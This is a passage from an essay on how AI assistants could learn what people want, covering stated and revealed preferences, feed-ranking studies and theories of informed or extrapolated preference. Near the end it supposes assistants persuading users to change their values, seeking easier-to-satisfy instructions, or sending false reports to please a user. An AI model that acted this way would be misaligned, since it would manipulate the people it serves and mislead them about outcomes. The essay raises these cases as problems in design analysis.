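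Questions can also measure how much she cares about the well itself, relative to her belief about it. Suppose she gives weight *w* to the well working and 1 − *w* to believing that it works, and is asked to compare two futures. In the first, the well works with probability *p*, but she will believe that it failed. In the second, it is certainly dry, but she will believe that it works. The first is worth *wp* to her and the second 1 − *w*. If she starts to prefer the first once *p* passes 0.5, then *w* is two thirds.

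In stated-choice analysis, economists describe hypothetical options to people and ask which they would choose. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, sees a "huge advantage" over studying real choices, because the options are "not limited by what nature offers". Health economists use the method to learn how people value states of illness.

Manski is interested in what people think about inequality, and he proves that their choices can reveal nothing about it. Suppose a nurse cares about her own income and leisure and also about how opportunities are spread across the country. Her working hours have no noticeable effect on the country, so she picks the hours that suit her best, exactly as a selfish nurse would. If she could set tax policy, she might give up a lot of income for a more equal society. The wells that Ines could not affect had no influence on her choices for the same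 reason. Manski's proof also covers people whose concern for others changes how much they value their own comforts, as long as they always prefer more comfort to less. He admits that some behaviour doesn't fit his result, such as small gifts to large charities.

### What can go wrong with an answer

Ines loses nothing by giving a careless or flattering answer. People tend to say they would pay more for something than they actually do, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. Researchers can measure this bias for an ordinary product by selling it to a second group. They can't do this with an outcome that Ines will never detect. The closest substitute is a paid choice on behalf of someone else, such as the choices about Alex's books.

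The bias does little harm if it inflates every answer by the same factor. Suppose Ines says she would pay $60 for the well to work without her knowing, and $40 to be certain that it works, whether or not it does. If both answers are three times too high, their ratio is still right and *w* is 0.6. But she may exaggerate only the first, because caring about a village sounds better than caring about her own peace of mind. If she would really pay $20 for the well and $40 for the certainty, *w* is one third.

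This second kind of exaggeration is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce it by having people put together a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. This method has the same weakness as asking about Boris or Alex, since people may hold a stranger to standards they don't follow themselves.

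Wording changes answers too, as it did when researchers replaced the experience machine with a pill. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) explains one way this can happen. Norman feels 3 out of 10 on hunger and 6 on tiredness, where higher is better. Asked how happy he is, he says 4, because he associates happiness with being well fed and gives hunger twice the weight of tiredness. Asked how satisfied he is, he says 5, although he feels the same, because he associates satisfaction with energy and reverses the weights. Similarly, Ruth could say that she wants "a happy marriage" whether she values Martin's love, his behaviour or her own confidence in him.

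A question may also leave out something that the answer depends on. If a researcher asks Ruth whether she would leave a husband who had only pretended to love her, her answer might depend on how old the children are and whether he is sorry. Manski suggests asking people for the probability that they would make each choice. Ruth could then express her uncertainty by answering 60 per cent, instead of having to say yes or no.

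People are also bad at describing what they want without help. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). They asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets users design their own. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, which topics belonged in it and what would make a post welcome or unwelcome. The rest revised their descriptions alone, using similar written guidance. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one built from their first description and 23 per cent had no preference. Revising alone brought no significant improvement.

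Popowski and colleagues think people plan for the typical case and overlook awkward ones. A perfect pretence is a very awkward case, and hardly anyone would mention it when describing the marriage they want. If an interviewer brought it up, Ruth might make up her mind on the spot, and her answer could depend on the wording of the question.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people tell an AI more through their choices or through their words. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each participant chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. Two pairs were easy, with one lottery clearly better, and five were hard. The other six tested for patterns that the standard theory of rational choice rules out. Participants then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent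 that would choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices as they wrote.

Next, she chose one option from each of 13 new, similar pairs. Ellis and Huang had two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predict these later choices. One copy was given only her first 13 choices, and the other only her instructions. Her bonus came from a lottery that either she or one of the agents had chosen, so she had a reason to choose honestly and write useful instructions. She didn't know that her later choices would serve as the test, so she wasn't tempted to make them match what she had written.

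| What the AI had to go on | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two of her choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

The gap between 71 and 74 per cent is more significant than it looks, because the AI could get 65 per cent right without knowing anything about the participant. Her instructions added six points to that and her choices added nine. Two choices from the hard pairs, or from the pairs that tested the standard theory, were enough to match the instructions. A conventional economic model fitted to the same 13 choices got 75 per cent right, so the AI had probably extracted most of the useful information in them.

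Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices, so written instructions can convey the information, but people don't use the right words. The AI's instructions were more than six times as long as people's and often mentioned expected value, whereas people wrote more about the "highest" prize or "chance".

Showing their choices helped people most when their preferences were hardest to describe. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. (The amounts are invented.) The second pair divides both chances by four, so under the standard theory she should prefer the same amount in both pairs. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Among people with none, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1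 percentage points and the accuracy of choices by only 2.6. Someone who gives extra weight to certainty has more to explain in instructions, but her choices reflect that weight even if she can't describe it.

Here too, individual results differed a lot from the average. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the agents to act for them, 56 per cent of those for whom the choice mattered picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. An assistant therefore can't just let its user decide which kind of evidence to rely on.

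It will also have to decide what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflict. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the later choices. Given both kinds of evidence in those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. The choice of model may therefore affect whether a person's instructions or her habits are followed.

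These results may not carry over to outcomes that people never detect. Every outcome in the experiment was an amount of money that the participant could receive, so the real outcome and the apparent one never differed. Thirteen choices between honest contractors wouldn't show whether Ines wants water or good reports, but she could make it clear by saying, "I want the well to work even if I never hear about it." The instructions written by an AI would leave this out, because they contain only what the AI could infer from her choices.

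Scoring agents by how well they predict later choices would not reveal the omission, because an agent that thinks Ines wants water and one that thinks she wants confidence would make the same prediction about which honest contractor she will hire. To compare what people say with what they choose fairly on this point, an experimenter would need decisions like those about Alex's books.

Ellis and Huang also treat what people choose as the truth about what they want. They note that people's choices might differ from what they say they want when they are impatient or want to look good, and leave such cases for later research.

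### What people click on and what they say they want

Most social media platforms rank posts by predicting what a user will click on, share or linger over, which treats engagement as a revealed preference. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked this against what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

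Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So time on the site was a poor guide to which political tweets users said they wanted, although it was consistent with their ratings of tweets overall.

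Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, most of this problem disappeared. The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a real feed ranked by stated preferences could look quite different. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences showed people less from their own racial or religious group.

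Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform that sincerely wants to please its users could still go wrong. Their comparison is with a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the reflective side stays interested with probability *q*. The impulsive side wants one more post with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. Each post is worth *v* to the reflective side while its interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and each costs *c* in time that she could have spent elsewhere. On average,

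posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *cp*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each line covers the posts she wanted to see, and the second covers those she viewed because she couldn't stop. With *v* = 2 and *c* = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
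| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

In the second and fourth rows she views ten posts, but one visit is worth 10 to her and the other nothing. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell the two visits apart. If it makes its content even harder to put down, she stops visiting altogether, and the platform sees its most engaged user suddenly leave.

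Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones. This is plausible when the choice is whether to eat crisps, but their model can't prove it. They also allow that some engaging content is good, since a post can be both hard to put down and worth seeing.

Where a post appears on the page affects engagement as well. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's front page. Posts lower down got about 40 per cent less engagement, though people didn't think they were worse. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices, so people's explanations can mislead as well as their clicks.

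None of this shows that people want real outcomes rather than apparent ones. Someone who lingers over an angry post can see all of it, and she regrets giving in to an impulse. Accuracy is different, because a reader who believes a false story may have the same experience as a reader of a true one. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that a rating service considered unreliable. When they built a feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. The study had only 20 participants, all selected because their words and behaviour differed, so it can't show how common such a gap is.

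Researchers have begun to test such feeds on real posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension collected posts from each participant's Twitter timeline. The researchers re-ranked the posts according to a chosen value and showed the result beside Twitter's ranking, on a separate site made to look like Twitter. They then tested whether participants could tell which was which. Like the Bluesky interviews, this tests whether a feed reflects what people asked for, but not whether they would still want it after months of use. Longer experiments can give less dramatic results. Milli and colleagues cite one on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months and found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards the other political side.

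### Letting choices weigh the feelings

Bernheim and colleagues combine choices with reports of feelings because they think neither is adequate alone. To show the problem with choices, they describe Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She splits it equally because she would feel guilty about keeping it, but she secretly wishes that somebody else would decide and give her everything. She can't reveal this wish by handing over the decision, because she would then feel responsible for the result. Someone who studied only her choices would conclude that she wants an equal split even when another person divides the money.

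Their method has three steps. First, people rate how each option would make them feel, such as how guilty or proud. Second, the researchers use people's choices to estimate the weight they give each feeling. Third, people rate outcomes that somebody else has imposed, and the researchers apply the same weights to those ratings.

Suppose Norma rates keeping everything at 4 for financial satisfaction and 3 for guilt, and an equal split at 2 and 0. If her choices show that a point of guilt cancels a point of satisfaction, keeping everything is worth 1 and splitting is worth 2, so she splits. If a computer gives her all the money, she feels no guilt and that outcome is worth 4. The method thus recovers her preference for being given all the money, even though she would never act on it.

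Bernheim and colleagues tried this with about 2,700 people recruited online. Participants chose between divisions such as $2 each, or $4 for themselves and nothing for a partner. They also rated divisions that a computer had imposed. Most used the main version of the ratings, which covered guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. Happiness and overall satisfaction predicted choices best, but guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction still helped predict them after the researchers accounted for both. Asking people only how happy or satisfied an option would make them therefore leaves out part of what influences their choices.

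Participants valued the same division more when the computer was responsible for it, by an average of $1.03 for the less equal divisions and $0.37 for the more equal ones. A government that copied people's own choices would therefore overestimate how much they want it to impose equality on them.

The method goes further than ordinary revealed preference, but it can't measure a preference about something a person never feels. Bernheim and colleagues assume that people's basic desires are all about their own mental states. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this excludes anything a person will never be aware of, cite Nozick's experience machine as an objection, and reply that "no definition of well-being avoids controversy entirely". That is a fair defence of a definition, but they also say that they judge people's welfare by people's own desires, which makes the assumption a claim about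 what people want. The choices about Alex's books count against that claim, since most participants paid for a fact that Alex would never discover.

Ruth would give the same ratings whether Martin loves her or only pretends to, so the method assigns both marriages the same value, whatever weights her choices imply. Researchers could add Martin's love to the list as an eighth item with its own weight, but no choice Ruth faces would reveal that weight.

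The ratings also don't show that participants care only about feelings. Bernheim and colleagues checked whether something other than the seven ratings made people favour the more equal division, and found almost nothing. However, each participant knew what the partner would receive. Someone who wanted the money to go to the partner for the partner's own sake would probably report more satisfaction when it did, just as a father feels relief on hearing that his daughter is safe. The satisfaction rating would then include the participant's concern for the real outcome, and that concern would look like a wish for satisfaction.

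The remaining option is to ask Ruth, but asking has its own drawback. Participants in the same experiment valued the more equal divisions $0.38 less when they knew which alternative the computer had rejected, so learning of another possibility can make an outcome less enjoyable. A question about pretence could have the same effect on Ruth, and it could also give her information about Martin. Suppose an assistant asks every user whose husband is pretending to love her, but only one in ten of those whose husbands do love them. If Ruth knows this and was 95 per cent sure that Martin loved her, being asked should lower her confidence to about 66 per cent. The assistant can avoid giving anything away by asking all its users, though some of them would probably still start to wonder.

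## Preferences people would hold after reflection

An assistant could try to estimate Ruth's reflective preferences, the ones she would hold if she were informed and had thought the matter through, instead of relying on the answer she gives today. Philosophers and economists developed the idea of reflective preferences long before anyone proposed it as a goal for AI, partly to explain how people can want things that are bad for them.

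### Forms of the idea

John Harsanyi (1982), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He wanted the standard to come from the person herself. If we say that someone wants what is bad for her, he thinks we can only mean that it conflicts with her own preferences at some deeper level. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he later called true preferences "informed preferences". In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, but his informed preference is for medicine A because, unknown to him, only A would work.

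In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, while nobody tells her what to value. Her desire is rational if it survives this process. Brandt counted only available facts, so if no evidence could expose Martin, Ruth could complete the procedure without learning that he is pretending. She could still imagine a perfect pretence and see whether her wish for real love survives. It might not, if Silverstein is right that people come to want reality because it usually makes them happier.

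Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an adviser, A+, who is a person A with complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings, an unlimited imagination and perfect judgement about how to achieve her ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find herself in A's actual position. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's view, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation. The adviser recognises those facts, but his opinion isn't what makes the fluids good.

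Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied the idea to AI. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is A but his volition is B. Under his proposal, a very powerful AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured further together. It would act only where these predicted wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that nearly everyone would object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, while people might never agree about pizza toppings.

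| | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Knowledge, care in reasoning, state of mind | The person's own preferences are the final standard |
| Brandt | Vivid and repeated attention to the available facts | Nobody adds values from outside |
| Railton | Knowledge, imagination, skill in choosing means | The person's actual circumstances and make-up |
| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, time and speed of thought, character, contact with others | The starting point, and people's own wishes about how to extrapolate from it |

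### What an adviser can tell apart

Harsanyi thought that informed people want real achievements, love and respect, even if an illusion of having them would feel the same. A fully informed adviser would know whether a well contains arsenic and whether Martin loves Ruth, and so could rank a real success above a convincing imitation. But this works only if the adviser chooses on behalf of the uninformed Ruth, as Railton proposed.

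Suppose instead that an informed Ruth chooses for herself. She would know what Martin feels, so her belief that he loves her would be 1 or 0. Even if she valued only her belief, she would prefer the marriage with love, because she would be miserable in the other one. Railton's adviser chooses for a Ruth who stays 95 per cent confident in either marriage. With the same numbers as before, and a belief-based value that rises in a straight line from −10 to 10, the results are:

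| | If Ruth values Martin's love | If Ruth values only her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Informed Ruth, Martin loves her | 10 | 10 |
| Informed Ruth, Martin pretends | −10 | −10 |
| Uninformed Ruth, Martin loves her | 10 | 9 |
| Uninformed Ruth, Martin pretends | −10 | 9 |

The adviser is in the same position as someone choosing books for Alex, except that the adviser has Ruth's values. It can therefore distinguish between the two possibilities, which was impossible from her choices alone.

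Railton saw a practical difficulty in giving a person so much knowledge. It may change the interests that the adviser is supposed to report, and the adviser may be unable to set its own feelings aside. An adviser who has just learned that Martin pretends might be horrified on Ruth's behalf, even if she would never have minded anything she didn't know about. Its horror would then look like evidence that she values his love.

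### Whether one adviser could compare many lives

An adviser needs more than a list of facts. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains that on these theories a person must grasp the various ways her life could go, in imagination as well as intellect. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could do this for all of those lives. The experience of some lives depends on not knowing the alternatives. For example, an adviser who remembers living in a dozen other ways can't experience life in a closed religious community as someone who has never left it does. The adviser could live each life under amnesia and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel saw little reason to trust the adviser's judgement after that.

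The same problem arises with trust. To feel what it is like to trust Martin completely, the adviser has to forget that Martin is pretending. However, Ruth's two marriages feel identical to her, so an adviser who knows what one is like also knows the other. Sobel's objection is much stronger when the adviser must weigh a modest real life against a blissful one in the experience machine, because those lives feel very different.

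Rosati also doubted that a person would have reason to accept the adviser's verdict. An adviser who knew everything might have such a different character that Ruth wouldn't recognise her as an authority on how to live. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her, so the theory can include the kind of person she wants to be. If Ruth hopes to become more honest with herself, her adviser should take that hope into account.

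Shemmer (2011) also limits the adviser, arguing in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that it can't reasonably want Ruth to want something that would be irrational for her to want. Its advice therefore depends on what it could reliably convey to her. If it couldn't give her evidence about Martin, it couldn't reasonably want her to want a divorce. This seriously restricts a theory about what Ruth should want. An AI system needs less from the adviser, because it could use the adviser's ranking of the two marriages without changing any of Ruth's desires.

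Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, calls theories that rely on an all-knowing adviser untenable. He defends a more modest standard based on what people can prefer when they have accurate information about their options and judge them carefully, even if that information is incomplete and their preferences are partly inconsistent.

### Whether there is a consistent preference to find

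Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object even to the modest version. Many economists who study bias treat it as a distortion and try to recover the preferences underneath, which the three call preference purification. In their view, this assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, but there is no general reason to think such agents "exist at all" (quoted in Fumagalli).

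A cafeteria customer might pick cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. She knows how both taste and how both will affect her weight, and she reasons correctly, but she wants whichever she sees first. She has no mistakes to correct, so there may be no hidden preference between cake and fruit. The same could be true of someone who refuses the experience machine but accepts the experience pill. If she understood both offers perfectly and still answered differently, reflection might not give her one settled view about reality.

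Fumagalli replies that nobody has to assume an inner agent. He uses a rule from Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel, which counts one option as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice depends on where the cafeteria puts the cake, the rule does not rank the options, unless one of her choices rests on a demonstrable mistake. Fumagalli also argues that inconsistency is rarely so widespread that researchers can learn nothing about people's preferences. People often revise circular choices once they notice them, and researchers can check whether people looked at all the options and understood them. Suppose someone would pay $20 for an item under one description and $35 under another. Researchers can still conclude that its value to her is between $20 and $35.

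These replies work well for cake and savings plans, but they don't help much with Ruth. Under Bernheim's definition, a choice is a mistake only if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with the information available to the chooser. Ruth's view of Martin fits all the information she has, so her decision to stay isn't a mistake and would count as evidence that she prefers the marriage she is actually in.

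Fumagalli acknowledges that philosophers dispute cases where people never learn that their preferences have come true, but he answers that many other cases are undisputed, since people usually do find out. That is a reasonable defence of a general theory of welfare, but it leaves out the cases that matter most here, in which people never find out. The range of possible values is more useful, because a system that can't tell whether a working well is worth $20 or $35 to Ines can still drill one that costs $15.

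### Finding preferences or making them

Reflection could also change what a person wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders about Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The computer scientist wants to know whether a large random grid could end up with every cell off. If someone taught the hunter-gatherer enough computer science to care about this question, it would be odd to say that he had wanted to know the answer all along.

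Yudkowsky accepts part of this. His Fred is also a hunter-gatherer, who would need years of education before he could write a program for an AI. Different possible futures of Fred would write different programs. Yudkowsky therefore describes an extrapolation's *distance*, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, and its *spread*, which is how unpredictable the result is. He calls contradictions *muddle*, as when a person would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Ruth wants Martin to love her" is probably a short-distance extrapolation, because she would agree as soon as she heard it. Whether she would give up a happy marriage to learn the truth may have a large spread, since it could depend on which friend she talked to first.

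A more hopeful view is that people learn about their values much as they learn about facts. Someone who always thought she wanted to be a lawyer may try it, hate it and conclude that she never really wanted it. On this view, feelings are evidence about values, and a person can discount a feeling when she finds another explanation for it.

Suppose Ruth feels horror at the thought of the experience machine. She might value reality, recoil from tanks and electrodes, or both. Suppose also that each has an independent probability of 50 per cent, either would always cause the horror, and nothing else would. Her horror then raises the probability that she values reality from 50 to 67 per cent. If she later discovers that hospital scanners horrify her too, and concludes that she does recoil from such equipment, the probability falls back to 50 per cent because her horror is no longer evidence that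 she values reality.

People do reason about themselves like this, but there may not always be a fact for them to discover. A woman who loses interest in singing whenever she is ill could say that illness hides her love of singing, or that she loves singing only when she is well. Both descriptions fit everything she will ever feel. Similarly, two people with the same feelings about the machine could reflect for years and reach different conclusions, one treating the wish for contact with reality as central to her values and the other dismissing it as a leftover from evolution.

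A defender can correctly reply that some uncertainty always remains about quantities we infer. Even if we knew the exact speeds of all the molecules in a gas, its temperature would still be very slightly uncertain. But here the remaining uncertainty may leave entirely open whether someone should enter the machine.

### Predicting a verdict nobody has heard

No learner can observe what Ruth would think after ideal reflection. For this reason, Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs, unlike actual preferences, which people show in their choices and statements. The learner has to use those choices and statements to predict what she would think, and they may fit several different predictions.

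Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a complete readout of Fred's brain, which would still need a rule for getting from the readout to a verdict. He jokes that a programmer could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Somebody has to choose a better rule, because the readout alone doesn't determine it, just as Ines's behaviour alone didn't determine how rational she was. Arbital warns that even "know more" is hard to define without relying on values, and that the proposal is much too complicated to be the goal of the first advanced AI.

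A more modest learner could use evidence from people who have already thought about the question. Suppose that 80 per cent of them conclude that it matters whether love is real, and 20 per cent that it doesn't. Before reflecting, 30 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second said "as long as I'm happy, I don't mind". Ruth now says the same thing. The probability that she would end up caring about real love is

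(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 60 per cent.

So the learner shouldn't simply take Ruth at her word, because most people who say this later change their minds. The numbers here are invented, but researchers could collect real ones by interviewing people before and after a weekend of discussion. Those interviews still wouldn't show what people would think after learning everything relevant. Demski's proposal that a machine should use the beliefs people would endorse also requires predicting what people would think after reflection.

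Yudkowsky suggests being more cautious about acting on a predicted wish to do something than on a predicted wish to prevent something. If people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, an AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. At a probability of 60 per cent, an assistant following this rule would refuse to coach Martin in pretending but wouldn't break up the marriage.

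### Someone who would still enter the machine

Owen has read everything about the experience machine. He knows he would forget entering it, and nobody depends on him. After months of thought, he still wants to plug in for life.

Harsanyi holds that if an addict considers the facts carefully and decides to quit, quitting is the addict's informed preference, even if he keeps giving in. If he decides after equally careful thought that he is better off continuing, Harsanyi says we must accept that too. The same applies to dying patients' choices about strong painkillers. Most would take them, but Freud refused because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. Harsanyi makes an exception for spurious preferences, which come from compulsion or self-deception. He expects informed people to give less weight to pleasures that rest on false beliefs, but he leaves the decision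 to them.

By this standard, a system should respect Owen's wish. If it kept him out because most people prefer reality, it would be replacing his values with theirs. This is consistent with Arbital's proposal that an AI should leave people alone on matters where their extrapolated wishes don't agree. But entering for life is irreversible, so a system has good reason to ask for more evidence than it would before a weekend visit.

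Yudkowsky thinks that when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But he doesn't apply this to a genie that warns Fred about a dangerous wish and then grants it anyway. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred with such a genie and killing him with a bullet. How far this applies to Owen depends on whether life in the machine is a harm or only an unusual choice, which hedonists and their critics dispute.

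It is harder to know whether the wish is Owen's own. Suppose 20 per cent of people would choose the machine after reflecting by themselves, and a persuasive assistant wins over a quarter of the rest. Out of 100 users, 40 now ask to enter, including 20 whom the assistant persuaded. All 40 can give reasons and would be content inside, so neither their explanations nor their later satisfaction would show which 20 were persuaded.

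A developer could have a random half of the users discuss the machine with independent advisers instead of the assistant. If 20 per cent of those users and 40 per cent of the assistant's users choose to enter, the assistant is responsible for about half of its users' decisions to enter. The comparison wouldn't show whether the assistant persuaded Owen. It also wouldn't show that the assistant did anything wrong, because it may have corrected a false belief, such as the fear that the machine would break down.

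If a fact changed Owen's mind, he should be able to confirm it from another source and reach the same conclusion. The developer could also tell him exactly how the assistant influenced him, have someone else make the best case for reality, and ask him again a year later. If the assistant had merely worn him down, he might reconsider, although a very skilled persuader could prepare him to keep his new view through all of these checks.

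Removing the assistant's reason to persuade Owen would be safer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system whose reward depends on its instructions may try to get instructions that are easier to satisfy. An assistant rewarded for satisfying Owen's preferences would have a similar reason to change them, since someone who wants only the experience of success would be easier to satisfy than almost anyone else. If the developer scored the assistant by Owen's earlier preferences instead, it would have no reason to change his mind, even to help him correct a mistake.

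The same problem affects predictions about all of humanity. Arbital notes that an AI can't just ask what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI will influence the answer. Without any AI, people might by then have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains.

### Preferences that change through contact with AI

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems always influence what their users want, so designers should control that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that come from a person's identity, and general values. In their model, a system's actions change both the world and the person's standards for judging it. In Ruth's case, an assistant could therefore change the function *u* as well as *s*, *o* and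 B.

Kanwal and Tran report no experiment of their own but draw on a large body of psychology. For instance, people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Few people have a firm opinion about perfect pretence, so an assistant that asked Ruth to choose between the two marriages might create the preference it then recorded, even if it wasn't trying to persuade her.

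They propose that changes in a person's preferences should fit together over time, rest on accurate beliefs, involve no manipulation and leave her more able to act for herself. She should also endorse the changes on reflection. This uses her reflective preferences to check each change, which is easier than predicting where all her thinking would end. The check is weakest for a change like Owen's, because a person who has come to care only about experience may approve of the change for making him happier.

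### A good assistant instead of satisfied preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think informed preferences are a suitable target when people change their minds because they have learned something. But preferences also change when people's values drift, when they deliberately take up a new way of life, or when they adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the theory doesn't determine which to satisfy. Adding up a person's preferences over her whole life would require deciding how much each period counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows how to turn coherent extrapolated volition into a working system.

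Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to give an AI system the standards that suit its role. A good assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm other people. Developers could train a system on human judgements about whether it meets these standards. They think RLHF already works roughly like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether it benefits them personally.

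This approach avoids some of the problems with Ines's well. An assistant that never sends false reports doesn't need to know how much she cares about water and how much she cares about good news. If Ines also had good reason to believe that it never sends them, she would trust a note on its own, and the assistant would have no reason to spend drilling money on a film.

Training the assistant to be this honest is harder, because a rater who doesn't know that the well is dry will mark a false note as truthful. Raters with better standards would look for different things, but they still wouldn't know that the well is dry.

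A good assistant would still have to learn what each user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. Suppose it discovers from Martin's diary that he has been pretending to love Ruth. It can't honestly tell her that he loves her, but honesty doesn't settle whether it should raise the subject. Respecting her autonomy seems to mean letting her decide whether to be told, but asking her now would reveal the answer.
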